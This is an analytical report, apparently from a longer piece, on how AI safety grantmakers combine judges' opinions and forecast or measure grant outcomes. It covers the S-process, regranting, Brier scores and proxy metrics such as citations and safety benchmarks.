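Averaging scores helps because judges' mistakes partly cancel. Suppose each judge's score is the project's real quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of n judges' scores then has a typical error of 10/√n points, or about 4 points for six judges.

Judges who read the same blogs and know the same people tend to make the same mistakes. If σ is the standard deviation of one judge's error and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the average of n judges' errors has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If each judge's typical error is 10 points and the correlation is 0.5, the average of six judges has a typical error of 7.6 points. The average of two judges with uncorrelated errors has a typical error of 7.1 points, which is as low as the error can get with a correlation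 of 0.5, however many judges are added.

Measures of inter-rater agreement can't detect shared error. If a whole panel overrates proposals from famous laboratories, the reliability formula counts that mistake as part of T, the real differences between proposals, which makes the panel look more reliable. No formula for combining the scores removes the mistake either, so the funder has to find judges who are likely to be wrong about different things.

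### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", to combine evaluators' judgments without averaging away one evaluator's enthusiasm. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the method favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, rather than those that excite every evaluator.

Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), chooses the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. In 2021, evaluators set three numbers for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those points. Evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves until a deadline. Tallinn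 draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how valuable he thinks it would be to let each one direct another dollar.

The algorithm then distributes money on behalf of each evaluator in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2021, each turn gave $1,000 to the project where that evaluator most valued an additional dollar, given what the project had already received from everyone. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

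Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each control $50,000. Ana values the first dollar to the deception detector at 10, and the value falls by 1 for every $10,000 the project receives. Ben values a study of how to verify an AI treaty in the same way, and each thinks the other's project is worthless. Both value a training course at 7 per dollar, however much of the $100,000 it receives.

| Project | Ana's value per dollar | Ben's value per dollar | S-process | Averaging |
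|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception detector | 10, falling | 0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Treaty study | 0 | 10, falling | $30,000 | $0 |
| Training course | 7 | 7 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

Ana gives to the detector for her first 30 turns, and Ben gives to the treaty study for his. Each project then has $30,000, and its next dollar is worth 7, no more than a dollar to the course. Both evaluators put their remaining $20,000 into the course. Averaging their curves instead would value the first dollar to either the detector or the treaty study at (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so the course, at 7, would get all the money.

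Which allocation is better depends on how often enthusiasts are right. One unit here is the value of $1,000 spent at a value of 1 per dollar. If Ana is right about the detector and Ben is right about the treaty study, the S-process produces 255 + 255 + 280 = 790 units. If both favorites are worthless, it produces 280. Averaging produces 700 either way. In this example, the S-process beats averaging only if each enthusiast has more than an 82% chance of being right.

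The S-process does badly here because the favorites are only slightly better than the course. If Ana had valued the detector at 70, ten times as much as the course, its average would have been 35 and it would have been funded under averaging too. So averaging passes over exceptional projects mainly when judges cannot or will not express how much better those projects are. The LTFF's scale stopped at +5, and in SFF's 2021 round no evaluator entered values that differed by orders of magnitude. The S-process is less sensitive to how people use numbers, because it never compares Ana's numbers with Ben's. If Ana multiplied all her values by 100, the allocation would stay the same, whereas in a simple average her values would largely determine the result.

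It does give evaluators a reason to bluff. Suppose a course needs only $40,000 and both evaluators consider it the best use of money. If both are honest, each pays $20,000. If Ana pretends not to care, Ben pays the full amount and Ana has another $20,000 to spend on the detector.

### What the method funded in 2025

SFF's 2025 round had 12 evaluators: six in a Main Track and three each in tracks devoted to freedom and fairness. SFF also added a simulated thirteenth, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which used the average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each track and the simulated evaluator recommended for every grant. These five show how widely they differed:

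| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, a research fellowship | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI, a safety research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

MIRI, PIBBSS and SecureDNA each got nearly all their money from one track. FAR AI and GovAI got most of theirs from the average, as the training course did in the example. Most evaluators did not necessarily dislike a project that got nothing from the average, since others may already have given it so much that another dollar was worth little. The average directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million and contributed to about a third of the listed grants. Another third got money from one track alone.

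The choice of evaluators probably mattered more than the algorithm. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The three Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per person, and the three Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million, or $0.6 million per person. The gap presumably reflects how much Tallinn valued each group's recommendations, though the evaluators also differed in how many projects they wanted to fund. Under the S-process, the funder still has to identify good evaluators, and nobody can tell Tallinn which evaluators' past grants reduced risk.

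### What evaluators say about it

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has been an SFF evaluator four times. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the method favorably, writing that the 2026 round had better tools and much better projects to fund than before, and that SFF is unusually good at getting evaluators not to game the system. But evaluators faced more than 200 applications, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once, and the process "was clearly breaking down." SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time.

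Another evaluator from that round wrote the much harsher *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF asked evaluators to spend one hour rating their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each. This evaluator, who like most of the others was new to grantmaking, does not remember reading any application in full. SFF's operator replied that evaluators divided the closer investigations among themselves and had to form opinions on only 50 applications. That still allows only 36 minutes per application within the 30 hours.

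A more basic complaint is that some curves did not represent what the evaluators believed, and an algorithm that follows the curves will reproduce their mistakes. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do anything useful with more than $1.7 million, until the author objected and the evaluator changed them. A commenter who was probably that evaluator endorsed the criticisms but thought the numbers had made more sense in context. The author also thought that most evaluators misunderstood how to value matching pledges, which are grants that pay out only if other donors give too.

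Applicants can also get more money by asking for more, because of the shape of the curves. If a project's first dollar is worth v, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at M dollars, and the evaluator's money runs out when the best remaining use is worth c, the project gets M(1 − c/v). With v = 10 and c = 5, an organization that could use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though its first dollar is worth no more than before.

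Despite these faults, *SFF is very suboptimal* calls the decisions "moderately good" and guesses that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz considers the specific criticisms valid. The evaluators' agreement about the software and the lack of time is strong evidence, because they saw both problems firsthand. The "more than half" estimate is only an impression, because none of them could see what the grants achieved.

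### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop SFF's software and runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a new version of the S-process in 2026. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Each evaluator submits a "funding order", which lists the projects they would fund if they were the only funder, in what order, and how much they would give each. Funders can then make a similar list of evaluators. For example, a funder might follow Alice until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's, then follow both. Funders can also pick projects themselves or bring their own evaluators.

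When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving budgets. Suppose one funder has a budget of $2 million and wants the project to receive up to $100,000 in total, while another has a budget of $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first funder pays $66,667 and the second pays $33,333. The second funder then pays the last $50,000 alone and contributes more overall, $83,333, despite having the smaller budget.

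Evaluators no longer have to attend meetings or look at every application, which addresses some of the complaints about SFF. The platform also lets funders give people budgets for immediate grants. If someone grants a project $10,000 from their budget and the next round funds the same project, the $10,000 goes back into that budget. SFF has a similar system of "speculation grants", and its speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Both systems let one person act quickly and have others review the decision later, but the reviewers also rely only on their opinions.

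Habryka planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round and announce recommendations by October 23, 2026. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The LTFF, which was closing, planned to contribute about $2 million. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the grants have since been decided.

Dividing the cost of a grant among several evaluators doesn't correct errors they share. Habryka initially named seven evaluators for the round. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, as well as Habryka himself and Caleb Parikh, who both managed the LTFF. Habryka chooses the evaluators unless a funder brings in someone else. By default, they can see one another's funding orders, and they see star ratings from Lightcone's staff before reading an application. All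 this saves time, but it also gives the evaluators the same first impression.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This pays for more careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading funders, who cannot check whether the advice was right. Mowshowitz, who recommends the platform, was also one of its first evaluators.

### Regranting and voting

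Regranting removes the need to combine opinions, because one regrantor's support is enough for a grant. Manifund gives each regrantor a budget, and the program has distributed $5.1 million through 331 grants, averaging about $15,000, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Joel Becker, a researcher at the AI testing group METR, provided all of the $150,000 that Lyptus Research, a small safety group in Sydney, raised on the site.

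Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each grantmaker knows a limited number of people and subjects. A researcher may hear that a talented colleague is about to leave the field for lack of a salary, and can act before a foundation has read an application. Adding regrantors is also easier than hiring staff, and Manifund can give more money to those who do well. For 2026 it hoped to raise $5 million, which could support 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

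The argument about local knowledge is convincing for small grants to people the regrantor knows well. The argument for rewarding good regrantors is weaker, because Manifund has to decide who did well without seeing outcomes. It supports its case with a list of successes it picked itself, including an early grant to the research group Timaeus.

Regrantors are also less independent than the rules suggest. Becker described the assessment of Lyptus as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues." Seven of the eight projects that received the most money in Manifund's 2025 program had more than one regrantor. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, all in February 2026. Each may have recognized good work independently, or some may have followed the others.

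Voting, by contrast, rejects more bad projects but also more unusual good ones. Suppose each of six judges has a 20% chance of recognizing an excellent but unusual project and a 5% chance of mistaking a useless project for a good one. If the judges err independently and any one can make a grant, the excellent project has a 74% chance of getting money and the useless one a 26% chance. If four of the six must agree, the chances fall to 1.7% and about 0.01%. With 20 useless projects for every excellent one, the one-judge rule funds about seven useless projects for each excellent one it funds. A hits-based funder could accept that. But if some of those seven are harmful, the rule can do more harm than good, and under both regranting and the S-process, a skeptic can only try to persuade people, because objections don't count against an enthusiast's money.

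### Whether one method beats another

The S-process, regranting and voting all aggregate opinions, so none of them adds information about outcomes. They could still improve decisions by making better use of what the judges know. Habryka supports the S-process by pointing out that earlier versions have distributed more than $100 million. This shows that funders are willing to use it and that it can handle large sums, but it isn't evidence that the grants were better than those a vote would have produced.

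A proper test would apply several methods of combining scores to the same applications and the same independent scores. Projects that every method funds don't help compare the methods, so the funder would choose at random among the projects on which the methods disagree. Two years later, the funder would ask people who did not know which method had picked each project to judge the results. They could assess only outputs and early signs of use, so a method might win by favoring projects that look impressive quickly.

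If one method's disputed choices succeed 20% of the time and another's 10%, the test needs about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. SFF's 2025 announcement lists 88 grants. At that rate, the test would take more than four years even if every grant were disputed. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a test.

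SFF could learn sooner from data it already has. It knows which grants came from one enthusiastic track and which came from the average, so it could have outsiders compare their outputs. SFF's operator says its software also records every edit. If those records include edits to the evaluators' curves, SFF could check whether evaluators' first values or their values after discussion better predicted what projects produced. It could also have a second panel judge the same applications separately, as NeurIPS did. A panel of six evaluators working 30 hours each would add 180 hours of work to a round that moved $34 million in 2025.

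## Forecasting what a grant will achieve

A forecast attaches a probability to a statement that somebody can check later, such as "80% chance that the researchers release a working tool by the end of 2027". Once enough of the dates have passed, grantmakers can find out how good their predictions were, which gives the funder feedback, though only on events it can observe. Averages, votes and the S-process don't provide this feedback because they combine opinions such as "this project looks promising", which nobody can later mark right or wrong.

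Open Philanthropy started recording such forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, says the write-up recommending a grant has an optional table where the investigator enters a probability, a statement and a date for each prediction. If the grant goes ahead, the predictions go into a database. The investigator later marks each one true, false or "not assessed", often while deciding whether to renew the grant. Investigators also get a chart showing how often their predictions at each level of confidence came true. Prieto (2022), in the workshop slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, calls this a "silver standard" feedback loop for a funder that may be unable to estimate its impact at all.

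### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a grantmaker is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements they consider 70% likely come true. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that will not. A grantmaker who says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated if half the statements come true, but their forecasts have no resolution and don't help in choosing between grants.

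The Brier score measures both at once. If p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then over N forecasts

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a grantmaker made three forecasts about the tool for detecting deception:

| Statement | Probability | Came true? | Squared error |
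|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers release a working tool within 18 months | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A leading conference accepts their paper | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| An AI company uses the tool within three years | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The Brier score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09)/3 = 0.163, which is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If a company had used the tool, the last squared error would have been 0.49 and the score 0.297, so three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

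Grouping the forecasts by stated probability splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the share of that group that came true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. If b is the overall share, uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends on the questions, not the forecaster. For example, a forecaster might put half of all statements at 80% and half at 20%, and 80% of the first half and 20% of the second might come true. The calibration error is then 0, the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, the uncertainty is 0.25, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

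### Open Philanthropy's results

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. The analysis covers the 743 that staff had marked true (382) or false (361). Their mean Brier score was 0.217, which the slides break down as 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

The calibration error of 0.004 is tiny, equivalent to a typical gap of about six percentage points between the probabilities investigators gave and how often their predictions came true. Removing it would have improved the score only to 0.213. Investigators were weaker at telling successes from failures, with a resolution about 15% of the maximum possible 0.25. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting predictions into two equal piles, "more likely" and "less likely", if 69% of the first pile and 31% of the second came true. That is clearly better than guessing, but untrained first-year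 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on a different set of questions, and they were not predicting the results of their own grants.

Investigators were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these predictions, so presumably five came true. If each had really had a 95% chance, three or more would have failed about 0.6% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Investigators were also overconfident, though less so, about events they considered very unlikely. Their predictions below 10% averaged 6%, and 12% of them came true.

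Prieto passes on Muehlhauser's explanation for why the forecasts were well calibrated but had poor resolution. People can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but resolution requires gathering information about the particular case, and most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) cites a training company's report that 80% of people become perfectly calibrated on trivia questions within a few hours, and also suggests that resolution depends more on knowing the subject. If so, a funder could improve its forecasts by spending more time on each one, although Prieto was unsure this would be worth the effort. According to the slides, accuracy also did not seem to be improving over time, which is disappointing because the forecasts were meant to help staff learn.

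Even Open Philanthropy's modest resolution may overstate how well its investigators could tell good grants from bad ones, because some predicted outcomes are harder to achieve than others. Suppose an investigator gives every grantee a 90% chance of publishing a paper and a 10% chance of changing a law, and is right about both rates. With equal numbers of each prediction, the resolution is 0.16, more than four times Open Philanthropy's, yet the investigator has not distinguished between grantees. To measure how well investigators can choose between grants, a funder would have to ask the same question about every applicant, including rejected ones who found money elsewhere.

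The data have other problems, most of which Prieto points out. The person who wrote a prediction usually scored it too, and may have picked easy questions or resolved ambiguous ones favorably without meaning to. Of the predictions that had come due, 602 had not been scored, mainly because investigators were waiting until active grants came up for renewal. If all of those had scored 0.25, the average for everything due would have been 0.232. The figures also cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, from farm animal welfare to COVID-19 vaccines. A quarter of its focus areas scored no better than 0.25, and Prieto does not say whether AI was among them.

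No later accuracy figures appear to be public. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which supported forecasting research and tools at other organizations, but it says its own grantmakers still often make predictions about grants. Most of the 1,448 predictions that were not yet due in 2022 should have come due by now, so Coefficient Giving could publish a much larger analysis, with a separate score for AI.

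GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar pattern in global health. Of 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 had resolved. Events that staff considered likely happened slightly less often than they expected, and unlikely events slightly more often. GiveWell also noticed that it and its grantees tended to underestimate how long work would take. So grantmakers can be overconfident even in a field with good evidence about outcomes.

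### Milestones, opinions, renewals and impact

A grantmaker can predict several things about a grant, and skill at predicting one does not guarantee skill at predicting another. Many of the examples Prieto published concern milestones. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Another example was a 40% chance that an Oxford research institute would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk, which Prieto marked true. Predictions like these test whether the grantmaker can tell which organizations will carry out their plans, but not whether the plans are good.

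Another investigator gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Someone who knows the expert's taste can predict this accurately without knowing whether the work is useful. If the investigator and the expert both overrate a line of research, the expert will praise it, and the investigator's Brier score will improve because of their shared mistake.

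A third example is a forecast of an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. The forecaster helps to decide this result, because an investigator who likes a grantee will probably predict renewal and then, two years later, recommend it. The forecast may still be useful for planning the budget, but if it comes true, that is only weak evidence that the first grant worked.

The published example that comes closest to forecasting impact is from animal welfare. It predicted that a grantee would "play a lead role" in securing more than 20 new commitments to cage-free eggs by the end of 2019, which would help over 20 million hens if companies kept their promises. Anyone can count the commitments, but deciding whether the grantee played a lead role requires judging what would have happened without it. GiveWell can get closer to impact by forecasting its own later estimates of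 cost-effectiveness. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would rate a water treatment program at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but it ended up with too little new data to update the estimate in time. An AI safety funder has no such estimate to forecast, so nobody will ever be able to score a prediction like "The detector will lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points," even if it is true.

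Suppose one grantmaker thinks the deception detector would make AI much safer, and another thinks it would mainly help companies build more powerful models. They could still assign the same probabilities to the researchers finishing the tool, an expert admiring it and the funder renewing the grant. They would then get identical Brier scores even though they disagree about whether to make the grant.

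Milestone forecasts are still worth making, because a tool has to be finished before it can protect anyone. If the researchers have an 80% chance of finishing a tool and a company has a 30% chance of using it once it's finished, there is a 24% chance that the tool gets used. A funder with enough scored forecasts can learn how far to trust both the 80% and the 30%, but those scores can't correct its estimate of how much safer the world is once a company uses the tool.

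Investigators may also start to pursue good scores for their own sake. In the slides, Prieto is "very scared" of this because investigators choose and score their own questions. Prieto also notes that the Brier score gives trivial and important predictions the same weight. Outsiders could write and score the questions instead, but they would need confidential information and a lot of context, and grantees might resent the outsiders' demands. According to Prieto, some staff saw little value in forecasting because it was disconnected from decisions.

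### Forecasts over decades

The effects that AI safety funders care about most may be ten or more years away. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at how accurate past forecasts over at least ten years had been and found little to learn from. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast, for example, expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The available sources gave figures for some years but not for 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often had no reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. A high success rate might mean only that the questions were easy, unless the forecasts could be compared with those from a simple method. Few studies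 could show which methods had made forecasts more accurate, and it was unclear how much any of this would apply to grantmaking.

Because of these problems, we don't know whether long-range forecasts are accurate. Muehlhauser also observed that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant decision are nearly impossible to state precisely, or would take far too much effort. The forecasts a funder can score will therefore tend to leave out these factors.

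*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. It scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants had estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. The table compares their results with Open Philanthropy's. Its last column divides resolution by uncertainty because low Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare. For example, someone who always said 0% on the 25-year nuclear questions would have scored 0.12.

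| Forecasters and subject | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Resolution as a share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, grants | 0.217 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.250 | 15% |
| Specialists, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 59% |
| Non-specialists, nuclear weapons | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 30% |
| Specialists, borders | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 | 26% |
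| Non-specialists, borders | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 | 30% |

Nuclear specialists had twice the resolution of other participants, while border specialists had no advantage. So experts can sometimes forecast decades ahead, but a funder can't assume that experts in a given subject can. The study had only 47 participants, 15 of them nuclear specialists, and it deliberately used slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. It was also fairly obvious that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to test a bomb. AI safety funders have no comparable list of countries or past cases from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

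A funder might try to avoid the wait by trusting the long-range views of people who forecast well over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests part of this idea using a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting competitions. After 38 questions had resolved, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. Good short-run forecasters may still be better at long-run forecasting, but they don't share a view of AI risk that a funder could adopt.

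Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 25% to what happened, and superforecasters 10%. The experts' knowledge of the subject helped, but a grantmaker who shared their expectations would still have undervalued projects that are useful only if AI advances quickly.

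### Predicting research results

Technical grants depend on a more immediate prediction about whether an experiment will work. In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a study in which 208 academics predicted how 15 incentives would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average of their forecasts was closer to the results than 96% of the individual forecasts, and academics with more citations or a higher rank did no better. If the same is true of grant forecasts, funders would do better to average several people's predictions than to look for the most eminent forecaster.

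Experts may also be able to tell which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, experts predicted about 20% of results correctly. Their accuracy was about 80% on the results they thought most predictable and only 5% on those they thought impossible to predict. Language models scored between 14% and 26% overall, but their ratings of predictability were not a reliable guide to their accuracy. A funder could therefore ask reviewers what results they expect from a project and how predictable those results are, and give their predictions more weight when they consider the results predictable.

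Language models have become much better at predicting the results of machine learning experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models did no better than random guessing at picking the more successful of two research ideas, unless researchers adapted them to the task. By October 2026, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had found real but limited skill. The researchers had AI models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Then they asked five models to predict how each of 269 changes would affect the program's score.

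The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from choosing the best one. But every model underestimated large effects, which is a serious weakness for a hits-based funder. When a change's benefit was two standard deviations above zero, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Accuracy also varied between tasks, with Opus 5.5 explaining 94% of the variation on one and 39% on another.

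Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, since the same experiment can give different results when repeated. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated this noise by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each, then asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing the previous score again and the lowest error the noise would allow. Special training may also help. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict the output of machine learning programs was correct for 78% of them, compared with 41% for the best general model.

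All these experiments produce a score within hours or days. A similar model could help a funder judge whether the deception detector will work on a given test. But a model that predicts whether passing the test makes AI safer would need a dataset of past answers to that question, and none exists.

### AI systems as forecasters and judges

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after winning by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached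 a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark.

AI forecasters could solve some of the problems Open Philanthropy's staff ran into. They never had enough time, so they wrote vague questions, guessed quickly and left many predictions unscored. A model could read each grant write-up, draft precise questions, make its own forecast without seeing the investigator's, and later check the outcomes that are public. The funder would have two forecasts for every question, and comparing their accuracy would soon show whether its investigators have information the model lacks. They probably do, since much of what matters about a small grant, such as whether the founder keeps promises, never appears in public. For the same reason, AI forecasters' success on Metaculus may not carry over to grants. A funder should run the comparison on new grants, because a recent model's training data may include the outcomes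 of old ones.

AI systems can also match experts in some kinds of research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a human expert.

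But researchers had already chosen the problems and defined success for both the models and the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their test leaves out choosing which problems are worth solving, which is a large part of a grantmaker's job. They also ran four of the tasks without telling the model how they would score its work. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. AI safety grantmakers never have a scoring function. Models also fall short on the everyday work of a research organization. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

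Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models gave higher ratings to their own finished work, although part of the preference disappeared once researchers controlled for the quality of the answers and of the judge. They found no similar bias in their own experiment, where models' predictions about their own ideas were no more optimistic than other models' predictions about the same ideas. The results may differ because Bansal's models had to predict a number that an experiment would reveal, whereas judging a report or a proposal leaves more room for taste.

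A proposal may get a higher rating than it deserves if the applicant wrote it with the same model that the funder uses to screen applications. The funder can check for this by having people rewrite some model-written proposals and having the model rewrite some human-written ones, without changing the plans. If the ratings follow the writing style rather than the plan, the funder should not use that model to screen applications.

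## Proxy metrics: papers, placements, adoption and later funding

A funder that wants a less subjective measure than expert judgments or forecasts can count what happens after a grant, such as papers, citations, companies using a tool, graduates in relevant jobs, or money from other funders. These counts are proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for an outcome the funder cannot measure. Anyone can check the counts, but it is much harder to know whether a higher count means less risk.

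### What makes a proxy valid

Doctors have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to appear, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. A treatment that changes the surrogate must also change the outcome, so a correlation between the two is not enough.

The standard example of a failed surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial randomly assigned patients whose extra beats responded to such drugs to receive either a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats, which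 were the surrogate, but apparently also caused fatal heart rhythms.

If a grant changes a proxy by ΔS, we can write its effect on the outcome as

ΔY = β × ΔS + δ

Here β is how much the outcome improves for each unit of the proxy, and δ is the grant's total effect on the outcome by other routes. A proxy works well if β is reliably positive and δ is small. In the heart trial, δ was large and harmful. For an AI safety grant, δ might include the effect of insights that help companies build more powerful models. Medical researchers can check a surrogate with trials that also measure deaths. Because AI safety funders can't do this, they have to split the path from proxy to outcome into steps and ask which steps anyone has checked.

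Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people game it. Researchers judged by their number of papers, for instance, can split each result into several papers, which leaves less time for research. Suppose a researcher needs 60 days to get a result and 20 days to write a paper. In 18 months, or about 360 working days, someone who writes one paper per result will produce 4.5 results and 4.5 papers. Someone who splits each result into three papers will produce 3 results and 9 papers. A funder that counts papers will prefer the second researcher, despite getting a third fewer results.

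Choosing projects by a proxy can mislead a funder even if nobody games the proxy. If citations have a correlation of 0.3 with a project's real value, projects two standard deviations above average in citations will typically be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in value.

### Citations and safety benchmarks

Citations indicate lower risk only if other researchers build on the cited paper and their work eventually changes how a company trains, tests or releases a model. A paper on detecting deception might collect hundreds of citations because it helps people make models more capable. Citation totals can also grow faster than the number of papers. When MATS recruited for summer 2026, it reported more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. A later notice reported more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. Citations had risen by about two-thirds and papers by about a third,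 and some of the increase must have come from new citations of older papers.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave, mostly measure how capable a model is, although their scores look closer to the outcome than other proxies. The researchers, several of them from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score, with higher benchmark scores always meaning safer behavior.

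| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
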